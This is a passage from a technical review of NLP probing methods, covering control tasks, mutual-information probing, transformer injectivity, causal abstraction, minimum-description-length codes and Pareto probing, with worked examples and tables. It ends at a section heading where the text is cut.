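The two controls show roughly how large the estimation errors are. If fastText stores a different vector for every word, then its vectors and the one-hot vectors both identify the word and nothing else, so the true gain over each must be the same. But for Tamil parts of speech, the estimated gain is −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over one-hot vectors, and for English it is 0.16 and 0.41. The whole difference is estimation error. FastText vectors are trained on large amounts of text, and similar words get similar vectors, so a probe can guess the tag of a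 word that is missing from the treebank. A one-hot vector for such a word is still random. The experiment therefore measures how easily a probe can learn from these vectors rather than how much information they contain.

### How control tasks and control functions are related

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. They first restate selectivity as a difference between cross-entropies instead of accuracies. The differences for control tasks and control functions then both equal I(T; R) − D + D′ plus a constant, where D′ is now the divergence of the control probe in each case. If a probe comes equally close to the ideal on the real task and on the control, the two divergences cancel.

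The argument that the remaining discrepancy is irrelevant depends on perfect randomisation, meaning that the control labels are independent of the vectors and the controlled vectors are independent of the real labels. The original methods satisfy neither condition. Hewitt and Liang's control labels and the vectors both depend on the word, so they are not independent. The controlled vectors, from fastText, leave only 0.39 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about English tags, whereas independent vectors would leave all of it.

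This changes what D′ measures. If the control labels were independent of the vectors, the ideal probe would output the overall frequency of each label. Any probe can learn those frequencies, so D′ would be close to zero. When each word has one fixed label and the vectors identify the word, the ideal probe makes no errors. D′ is then the entire control cross-entropy, and it measures how badly the probe memorises words. The equivalence therefore holds for idealised versions of the two methods, but not for the methods the two papers used.

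Zhu and Rudzicz also tested the claim by training taggers for English, French and Spanish with more than 10,000 different settings. The rank correlation between selectivity and estimated gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as high agreement, because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one of the two methods gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are weak by ordinary standards, so it would be fairer to say that the choice of score changes the ranking of probes about as much as the choice of control does.

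Ranking probes by estimated gain can also mislead when a probe and its control share the same settings, as in Zhu and Rudzicz's work, because settings that work poorly for the control raise the estimated gain. Pimentel and colleagues avoid this by optimising the two probes separately.

### Why BERT's vectors contain exactly as much syntax as the sentence

The control functions have to recover a word from its vector. To make this possible, Pimentel and colleagues assume that every contextual representation is unique, so two vectors are never equal if they come from different sentences or from different positions in a sentence. This assumption turns out to have much larger consequences than making the control functions work.

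Let S be the sentence and BERT(S) the sequence of vectors that BERT computes for it. Since BERT computes the vectors from the sentence, the data-processing inequality gives

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

If the vectors are unique, no two sentences produce the same sequence, so there is a function BERT⁻¹ that recovers the sentence from its vectors. Applying the inequality to that function gives

I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

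Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the sentence's syntax as the plain sentence does. The proof relies only on BERT giving different sentences different vectors, so it applies equally to any layer of any network that does the same, even an untrained one.

### Tests of the uniqueness assumption

Pimentel and colleagues call the assumption mild. They argue that two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share a vector, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. Counting alone doesn't establish this, since a network could assign the same vector to every sentence even with uncountably many available. They add that vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would never coincide, but a network's vectors are not drawn at random.

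In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) give a rigorous argument that decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most text generators, almost certainly map different inputs to different final vectors. For any two different inputs, the squared distance between their final vectors is a function of the network's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a kind of smoothness, because every component of the network is. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The distance is not zero everywhere, since one can easily construct a parameter setting that separates the two inputs. Parameters drawn at random at the start of training therefore have zero probability of giving both inputs the same vector. A step of gradient descent stretches and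 bends the space of parameters but almost never flattens it, so training does not move the network onto the set where the distance is zero either.

They then looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 texts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same final vector in any model or layer. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold for a collision. They also took the ten texts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

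Rounding could still give two texts the same representation, since the proof treats numbers as exact. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no such collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with internal values rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. The hardest pairs to separate also moved closer together as texts grew longer.

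The proof does not cover BERT, because it applies to decoders, where a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it, while BERT's vectors depend on the whole sentence. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves uniqueness for transformers with random initial weights, but not for trained ones. Nothing in the evidence suggests that BERT is an exception, and the smoothness argument does not obviously depend on the direction of attention, so the assumption is probably safe for BERT at ordinary precision.

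The equality above cannot be assumed for single vectors in a decoder. The vector for "love" at the start of "love is blind" is identical to the one at the start of "love your neighbour", where the word is a verb, because the network has not yet processed any other words. The full sequence of vectors still identifies the sentence, so the equality holds for the sequence, but the vector of one word contains less information about its tag than the sentence does. Mutual information can therefore reflect which words were available when a vector was computed.

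Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that the sentence can be recovered in practice. Their algorithm works from left to right, running the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's internal vectors without an error, taking 28 seconds on average. They conclude that missing information is not the reason when a probe fails. But the algorithm needs a copy of the network and a vector for every position, so its success is weak evidence of what a small supervised probe could learn to read.

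### What a perfect probe would measure

With perfect probes the divergences vanish, and each of BERT's vectors is as good as the sentence it came from. The gain over word identity, writing W for the word, becomes

I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W)

This is how much a sentence reveals about a word's tag to someone who already knows the word. BERT no longer appears in the formula, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would provide insights about language, not about the representations. They even call the search for syntax in contextual vectors nonsensical under their own definition, since the answer is known in advance.

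The recommendation to use the most accurate probe then loses much of its purpose. If the goal is to estimate I(T; R), and this equals I(T; S), the tightest estimate may come from training the best available tagger on plain sentences and ignoring BERT altogether. As probes improve, the estimates for BERT, a rival network and an untrained one should all approach the same number, so the differences researchers hoped to find would disappear. The search for informative neurons would also be futile, because the counting argument for uniqueness works in one dimension as well as in 768, which implies that the exact value of a single neuron would identify the sentence.

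Mutual information is a sound measure of whether a representation contains the information, but for most networks we know it does before anyone trains a probe. Networks differ in how hard the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and close by asking researchers to formalise ease of extraction, which they do not attempt. They warn against measuring it by the number of layers in a probe, because a network with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough. They suggest that a better representation should make its probe easier to learn. V-information, which counts only the information that a restricted set of predictors can use, is the one earlier attempt they acknowledge as a possible formalisation.

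### The same problem in causal abstraction

Some researchers hoped to avoid the dispute over probes by intervening on networks instead of reading from them. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for those variables inside the network. An invertible alignment map translates a layer's vector into new coordinates, some of which are reserved for each variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, translates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The intervention succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that succeed.

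Alignment maps are usually linear, but the definition does not require it. Sutter and colleagues, including Tiago Pimentel, prove that without the linearity restriction, any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the task. The proof again requires each input to have a unique vector, so that a sufficiently complex map can compute the value of any variable from that vector. It also assumes that every layer has some vector leading to each possible output, so that the map can turn the altered coordinates into a vector that produces the desired output. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs are countable and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

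The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob had lunch, and Bob gave the bill to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had a single variable, the order in which the names appear. Of four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet with a non-linear alignment map, the algorithm fitted all four perfectly even when their weights were still random.

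Linear maps gave more plausible results. During the largest model's training, they approached a perfect fit only towards the end, roughly as the model's own performance improved, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but a non-linear map showed no such difference. Sutter and colleagues say that such results incline them towards linear maps, but that they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

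The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a different set for testing, the non-linear map failed. Testing on new words is therefore a practical check that neither theorem rules out, since a map or probe that has merely memorised its training words should fail.

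## The description-length case for charging for effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, EMNLP 2020) proposed measuring ease of extraction in bits. The measure comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest description of the data. A good probe shortens the description of the labels, but the probe also has to be described, so a larger probe is worth using only if it saves more bits on the labels than its own description adds.

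In an essay accompanying the paper, Voita (2020) gives a reason to avoid Hewitt and Liang's search for selective probes, namely that nobody knows whether settings chosen for one task suit another task.

### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Suppose Alice has n contextual representations r₁, …, rₙ and their labels t₁, …, tₙ, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, she can use the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label. If she and Bob both have a trained probe q, she can use short codewords for the labels to which q assigns high probability. The message length is then within about one bit of −Σ log₂ q(tᵢ | rᵢ), and this sum is n times the probe's cross-entropy.

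But Bob does not have the trained probe. If the codelength left out the probe, Alice would pick one that had memorised every label, and the message would shrink to almost nothing. The codelength therefore has to include whatever Bob needs to reconstruct both the probe and the labels. Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways, without building a transmission system.

### The variational code

The direct way is to send the probe's weights and then the labels. Sending thousands of weights to many decimal places would be very wasteful, because most of them do not need to be exact. The variational code replaces each weight with a probability distribution that is wide if the exact value hardly matters. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α over the weights θ. Training then finds a distribution β that makes the following total as small as possible:

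L(β) = KL(β‖α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(tᵢ | rᵢ)]

The KL divergence from the prior to β is the description length of the probe, and the other term is the average description length of the labels when the weights are drawn from β.

Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training gives the weight a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight takes 6.6 bits to describe. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, it takes 1.2 bits. A weight that stays at its prior takes no bits, so a probe with a million weights can have a short description if the task needs only a few of them.

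The total has a simple relation to Bayesian statistics. Write p(t | r) for the probability of all the labels averaged over the prior, which statisticians call the evidence. By Bayes's theorem,

L(β) = −log₂ p(t | r) + KL(β‖posterior)

where the posterior is the exact distribution of the weights given the labels. The second term is never negative, so the variational code can only overestimate the Bayesian codelength −log₂ p(t | r). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which traces the method to work by Hinton and van Camp in 1993, likewise describes it as an upper bound.

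Voita and Titov chose a prior that drives many weights to zero and removes whole units from the probe, so training also shows how large a probe the task needs.

### The online code

The online code avoids sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends a small first block of labels with the uniform code, and both of them train the probe on that block. Their probes are identical because they follow the same procedure, so Alice can use hers to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

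The example below uses invented numbers. Alice sends 800 binary labels, once with representation A and once with representation B.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: cost | B: bits per label | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.50 | 50 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.30 | 60 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 labels | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 100 |
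| Total | | | 310 | | 410 |

The probes predict the last block equally well, so their final cross-entropies would not distinguish the representations. The code for B is 100 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly. Alice encodes each label before the probe trains on it, so memorising labels shortens the code only if the same pattern comes up again later.

Voita and Titov also split the length of the online code into a data part and a model part. The data part is the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob already had the probe trained on all of them. If that were 0.20 bits per label, or 160 bits in all, for both representations, the model part would be 150 bits for A and 250 for B.

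In their experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the dataset. They used a development set of 40,117 labels to decide when to stop training their ordinary probes. If the online code used the same rule, Bob would need those labels too, and the codelength does not include them.

### Parts of speech in ELMo

For their main test, Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which every distinct word has one random tag. The inputs were ELMo's vectors for the 950,028 words of the Penn Treebank's training set. The probe was Hewitt and Liang's MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which had shown low selectivity. The uniform code for these labels takes about 5,100 kilobits (kbits).

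| ELMo layer | Task | Accuracy | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real tags | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real tags | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real tags | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags need a much longer code. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not, but the two scores arguably measure different things. Layer 0 has one fixed vector per word, which is enough to determine the word's random tag but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Accuracy reflects this limit, while codelength also reflects the effort of learning a separate random tag for each word.

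Part of that work is unavoidable whatever the network. A random tag follows no rule, so on average any code must use the full entropy of the tag distribution for each distinct word. With 40,000 distinct words and 4 bits per tag (round figures for illustration), the tags alone take 160,000 bits. Real and control tasks would therefore differ in codelength even if the vectors only identified words. This also answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection that a lookup table solves the control task without any learned parameters, because Bob does not have the table and Alice has to send its entries.

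The networks that remained after pruning show a similar contrast. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Real tags: inputs and hidden units left | Control: inputs and hidden units left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

At layer 0, the remaining units have about 17,000 weights in total for the real tags and 127,000 for the control. This agrees with Hewitt and Liang's finding that a small hidden layer is enough for tagging.

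### How stable the results are

Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the control task than on the real tags. The variational codelength stayed between 159 and 163 kbits for the real tags, and ranged from 254 to 336 kbits for the control. Codelength also varied little with the probe's random starting weights. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 with one random seed and at layer 2 with another, but the layers' codelengths remained clearly different across five seeds.

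The code lengths for the real tags are stable across the ten probes because even the smallest probe has enough units for them. The control code lengths vary more, from 611 to 875 kbits at layer 2. The test included no linear probes and did not vary the prior or the size of the dataset, which limits how far the stability result applies.

In all ten settings, the real tags had a shorter code on layer 1 than on layer 2, whereas selectivity was higher on layer 2. The control codes support the earlier explanation that words are easier to recognise from layer 1. That may also help a probe learn the real tags there, since most words usually have the same tag each time they appear. Codelength increases when a probe has to memorise words, but it does not show whether a short code relies on word identity or on the network's analysis of the sentence.

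### Dependency labels in trained and random networks

The other main comparison was between ELMo and a copy with random weights above layer 0. One of the seven tasks was labelling dependency edges, as in Pimentel and colleagues' experiment, so its results concern the types of edges rather than the shape of the whole tree.

| Representation | Accuracy | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
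|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 80.9 | 158 | 175 |
| Layer 1, random | 90.3 | 103 | 106 |
| Layer 1, trained | 94.0 | 80 | 74 |
| Layer 2, random | 90.4 | 103 | 106 |
| Layer 2, trained | 92.8 | 94 | 82 |

Both codes are shorter for the trained network than for the random one, but the probe is also more accurate on the trained network. On layer 1, training the network reduces the probe's errors by 38% and the codelength by 22% or 30%, depending on the code. Compared with layer 0, the trained layer 1 shortens the variational code by 78 kbits and the random layer 1 shortens it by 55, so much of the improvement comes from mixing in information from other words, even at random. After pruning, the probe for the trained layer 1 had 38 and 85 hidden units, and the one for the random layer had 40 and 98, so the shorter code did not come from a much smaller architecture.

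Voita and Titov say that their two codes agree. This surprised them because earlier work on images had found variational codes far longer than online codes. Across the seven tasks, the agreement is good but incomplete. In the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 is longer for the trained network (56.8 kbits) than for the random one (54.3), while the online code is shorter for the trained network (55 kbits against 65). The codes also rank layers 1 and 2 of the trained network differently, by small margins, for named entities and for relations between nouns.

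Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) doubt that such comparisons need codelength. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, they examined 17 datasets, including the dependency labels above, and found that many test items also occur in the training data. Memorization alone could answer 38% of the test items for the dependency labels. They removed such items and tested probes on BERT, RoBERTa and versions of both with random weights. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell further for the random networks, usually by more than twice as much. Ordinary linear and MLP probes then clearly separated the trained networks from the random ones.

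They conclude that MDL probes are not inherently better at this job. Their remedy is simpler and fixes a problem that codelength does not address, because repeated items in later blocks also shorten an online code. But it applies only to comparing final accuracies and does not measure how much training data a probe needed to reach them.

### How codelength relates to mutual information

The saving over the label entropy cannot exceed the mutual information, just as with a probe's cross-entropy. If L is the expected total codelength and n the number of labels,

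H(T) − L/n ≤ I(T; R)

This bound is usually looser than the one from cross-entropy, because codelength also includes the bits needed to describe the probe. Voita and Titov measure compression against the uniform code, so their figures also include savings that come only from knowing which labels are common.

For a fixed family of probes, the extra codelength per label approaches zero as the dataset grows. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), Grünwald and Roos give the standard approximation. For a well-behaved family with k parameters and a dataset of n labels, the codelength exceeds that of the best-fitting member by about (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. With 1,000 parameters, the logarithmic term is about 6,600 bits for 10,000 labels (0.66 bits per label) and about 10,000 bits for a million labels (0.01 bits per label). The approximation covers linear classifiers but is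 unlikely to hold exactly for a neural network with many redundant weights.

With enough data, the codelength per label thus approaches the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach. If the family can represent the true probabilities, that limit is H(T | R), and the codelength per label, like mutual information, cannot distinguish networks that all preserve the sentence. However, the total number of extra bits does not vanish. If two representations have the same conditional entropy, their total codelengths differ only in the number of bits needed to learn or describe their probes. This difference is a reasonable measure of ease of extraction if the choices behind the code are reasonable.

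### The choice of prior

One of these choices is the prior. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that getting a code from a family of probability distributions requires choosing how to turn the family into a single distribution over the possible labels. Different choices give different codelengths.

In the earlier illustration, a weight of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01 took 6.6 bits to encode. If the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, the same weight takes 9.3 bits, and if it is 0.1, the weight takes 75. Rescaling the vectors can also change the code length. If a network's vectors were ten times as large, a linear probe would need weights a tenth as large to make the same predictions, and each would take 9.3 bits under the original prior. The code would be longer even though the network contained the same information in the same geometry. Comparisons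 between layers are therefore doubtful if their vectors differ in scale and the prior does not adjust.

The prior also determines which probes count as simple. One prior gives shorter codes to probes with few active units, while another, corresponding to a nuclear-norm penalty, favours low-rank weight matrices. With more data, the choice of prior matters less per label, but the difference in total bits can remain.

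Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) use the data to choose the prior. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, they score each pair of representation and probe by its evidence, p(t | r), and compare representations using the best probe for each. Maximising the evidence is the same as minimising the Bayesian codelength. A probe that is too simple gives the correct labels a low probability, and so does one that is too flexible, because it spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels. The candidates were linear probes and neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. They varied in the strength of their weight decay, a penalty on large weights that amounts to a normal prior.

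They applied the method to 28 tasks. For tags and dependency labels in six languages, linear probes seldom had the highest evidence, except on vectors without information. FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, had higher evidence than multilingual BERT for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish, but BERT had higher evidence for dependency labels in every language. Penalising complexity therefore does not automatically favour linear probes, since a hidden layer can save more bits than it adds.

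Linear probes could also be too complex. A linear probe with too little weight decay overfitted on German parts of speech and had lower model evidence. Immer and colleagues also gave every weight of an English tagger its own decay strength, and the method pushed a large group of weights to zero. They suggest that the best probe may often be a linear one that ignores part of the vector.

Choosing the prior from the labels is convenient, but Alice would then have to tell Bob which prior she had chosen, which would lengthen her message. Grünwald and Roos include the extra length needed to choose among models, which is negligible for a short list. It is harder to ignore when every weight has its own setting, because Alice then has as many settings to send as weights.

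Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat trained ones. This supports the method less than it seems to, because each word's random vector was independent of everything in the sentence. The earlier puzzle was about untrained networks, whose vectors depend on the words and can contain a lot of information about them.

### The size of the dataset

Codelength also depends on how many labels Alice has to send. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the number of labels can reverse a ranking of representations. They used ELMo's layers and the same part-of-speech task and probe as Voita and Titov. The table gives codelengths relative to layer 1 for a small and a large dataset. The last column gives the number of labels a probe needed to reach a loss of 0.1 per label on new data.

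| ELMo layer | Codelength, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.76 | more than 474,838 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest with 474,838. A plausible explanation is that a probe quickly learns the usual tag of a common word from fixed vectors, but can never determine from them which tag an ambiguous word has in a particular sentence.

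Their theoretical example shows the reversal. The input is a string of d bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that equals the label 90% of the time. The single bit is useful immediately but always leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per label. The raw string is useless until the learner works out which positions count, which takes about d examples. After that, the learner predicts perfectly. With d = 1,000, encoding 1,000 labels takes about 469 bits with the noisy bit and 1,000 with the raw string. Encoding 10,000 labels takes about 4,690 bits with the noisy bit and still about 1,000 with the raw string.

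Whitney and colleagues therefore propose surplus description length. The researcher chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and the measure adds up only the loss above it:

Surplus = Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − ε)

Here Lᵢ is the expected loss on new data after training on i labels, and the sum continues indefinitely. In the invented example with 800 labels, setting ε to 0.25 bits gives a surplus of 110 bits for A and 210 for B. If Alice sent another 800 labels at 0.25 bits each, both codelengths would rise by 200 bits, but the surpluses would stay the same. When the dataset is too small for the probe to reach ε, the method gives only a lower bound on the surplus. On ELMo with ε = 0.1, layer 2 had 2.6 times the surplus of layer 1, and layer 0 had at least 15 times.

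This removes the dependence on dataset size but makes the ranking depend on ε. In the noisy-bit example, the bit ranks first for any ε above 0.469. For any ε below that, the raw string ranks first, because the bit can never reach the target loss. Choosing ε is still an improvement, because a researcher can justify a target loss, whereas the size of a treebank depends on how much text someone annotated. For probing, though, the reversal itself is informative. A probe can easily learn to guess the tags roughly from layer 0, but it needs layer 1 to guess them accurately. A plot of loss against the number of training labels shows both facts, whereas a single codelength combines them.

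### The learning algorithm, and recent uses

The surplus measure still depends on how the probe learns, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge. The raw string in their example becomes useful after about d labels only if the learner exactly solves the equations those labels give. Gradient descent is bad at this kind of problem and might need far more labels. An online codelength therefore describes a representation together with an architecture, an optimiser and a training schedule. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several algorithms, which would reduce the harm from one poor choice, but the result would still depend on which algorithms were included.

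Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) build this dependence into their definitions in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They apply the online code to fine-tuning, in which the language model continues to train on a new task, to distinguish training that brings out an ability the model already had from training that teaches a new one. Excess description length is the online codelength minus the number of bits the final model would need to encode the same number of new labels. If the final loss on new data in the invented example were 0.25 bits, the excess would be 110 bits for A and 210 for B. These are lower than the model codelengths of 150 and 250 bits because the final model's loss is higher on new data than on its training data, and the excess does not count what the model merely memorised. The order of the examples also affects the codelength, so Donoway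 and colleagues say experiments should use the same order or average over several.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used the online code much as Voita and Titov did in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, which tests methods that mark the words behind a language model's answer. They trained a probe to predict, from the five highest importance scores, whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory. They reported codelength alongside normalised mutual information, which they considered prone to overfitting because it doesn't penalise complexity. The two measures showed similar trends across five models and four datasets, so the penalty made little difference to their conclusions.

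*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines codelength with control tasks to probe Chronos, a time-series forecasting model. It considers a probe selective if the code is short for the real task and no shorter than the uniform code for the control. None of the ELMo probes in Voita and Titov's main experiment would meet this criterion, since their longest control code was about a seventh as long as the uniform code. A control that gives each word a fixed random tag is learnable by design, so the criterion makes sense only for controls that leave the probe nothing to learn.

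## The Pareto case for reporting accuracy against complexity

A codelength adds the bits needed to describe a probe to the bits needed to correct its errors, so it fixes how much extra accuracy justifies a given amount of extra complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, measure accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes of different complexity on each representation and plot the accuracy of the best ones at each level of complexity.

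Three of the four authors (Tiago Pimentel, Adina Williams and Ryan Cotterell) had written *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which appeared a few months earlier. They still accept its conclusion that looking for syntax in contextual vectors is nonsensical if probing means estimating mutual information. But they treat this as a reason to judge probes differently. The fourth, Naomi Saphra, had argued in work with Adam Lopez that linear probes can miss information stored in another form.

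### Accuracy alone and simplicity alone

If probes are judged only by accuracy, looking for the best part-of-speech probe is the same task as building a part-of-speech tagger, and a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network.

Considering only simplicity is equally unhelpful. One-hot vectors identify only the word, but the word usually determines its tag, and a very simple probe cannot use much more than the word's identity. When Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues restricted linear probes tightly enough, one-hot vectors gave better accuracy than BERT in all five languages they tested. They call it nonsensical to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more linguistic structure. Hewitt and Manning had compared BERT with ELMo at different ranks of B, but without one-hot vectors as a baseline.

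Few supporters of simple probes would recommend the simplest probe possible. Hewitt and Liang, for example, looked for probes that were selective without losing much accuracy. But any single probe family represents only one level of complexity, and the representations might rank differently at another. Plotting accuracy across the whole range avoids having to justify the choice of one level.

### The frontier and the hypervolume

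A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the comparison is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such probes. In the invented example below, a researcher trains four probes on representation A and two on representation B, and measures their complexity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy | On the frontier for its representation | On the joint frontier |
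|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 50% | yes | no, B1 beats it |
| A2 | 0.4 | 80% | yes | yes |
| A3 | 0.6 | 70% | no, A2 beats it | no |
| A4 | 0.8 | 90% | yes | yes |
| B1 | 0.1 | 60% | yes | yes |
| B2 | 0.5 | 65% | yes | no, A2 beats it |

B is better for very simple probes, and A is better for the rest. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues call a representation Pareto dominant if it appears on the joint frontier, so by their definition both A and B are Pareto dominant.

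The Pareto hypervolume condenses a frontier into one number. Let a(c) be the highest accuracy of any probe whose complexity is at most c, or zero if there is no such probe. Up to a maximum complexity M, the hypervolume is the average height of this curve:

H = (1/M) ∫₀ᴹ a(c) dc

With M = 1, A scores 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.60, and B scores 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.565. The term "volume" makes more sense with three or more quantities, as when *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) compares neural networks by their error and two measures of their size. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) explains that the hypervolume is generally measured from a reference point worse than every attainable result. For A and B, that point is zero accuracy at complexity M.

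The choice of M can decide which representation scores higher. B leads by 0.48 to 0.36 when M = 0.5, but A leads by 0.87 to 0.64 when M = 10. As M grows, each score approaches the accuracy of the best probe, however complex that probe is. A high M therefore amounts to ranking by accuracy alone and a low M to ranking by simplicity, the two extremes the method was meant to avoid.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues note that the hypervolume is undefined without a bound, but they do not discuss how the bound affects the ranking. They also advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves. This is good advice because the frontier depends only on the order of the probes, so plotting complexity on a logarithmic scale would change the areas but not the frontier.

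### Rank and nuclear norm

Two of the paper's four complexity measures, rank and nuclear norm, apply to linear probes. A linear probe multiplies a vector by a matrix W to get one score per label, then turns the scores into probabilities. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input along certain perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. A matrix with singular values 3, 0.5 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 3.5. A matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 50 has a lower rank but a much higher nuclear norm, so which probe counts as simpler can depend on the measure.

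To limit the rank to r, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues write W as the product of two matrices that pass through only r dimensions. To control the nuclear norm, written ‖W‖∗, they minimise

−Σ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖∗

A larger λ gives a smaller norm. The rank limit rules out some functions, whereas the penalty only makes training less likely to produce them. The paper describes this as the difference between a probe's capacity and its bias.

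They expected any restriction to lower accuracy, because linear probes have few inputs and many training examples. Restriction does not always do so, since Immer and colleagues found a linear probe that overfitted on German tags. The Pareto frontier can handle such cases, because it excludes an unrestricted probe if a restricted one is more accurate.

The paper also connects the penalty to description length, since penalising W is equivalent to choosing a prior over W. It proposes a prior proportional to exp(−(λ/2)‖W‖∗²) and identifies it with a matrix normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to matrices. This identification is wrong, and the error remains in the revised version published by the conference. It replaces ‖W‖∗² with tr(WᵀW), the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared singular values, whereas the squared nuclear norm is the square of their sum. For singular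 values 3 and 4, the squared Frobenius norm is 25 and the squared nuclear norm is 49. The two are equal only if W has at most one non-zero singular value.

The error changes which probes count as simple. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 and a matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 5 both have a squared Frobenius norm of 25, so the normal prior favours neither. The nuclear norm penalty favours the second, whose nuclear norm is 5 rather than 7. A prior proportional to exp(−λ‖W‖∗) would match the penalty used in training, which is not squared. The connection to description length therefore still holds, but with a different prior. The experiments do not use the derivation, so the error does not affect their results.

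### Memorising shuffled data

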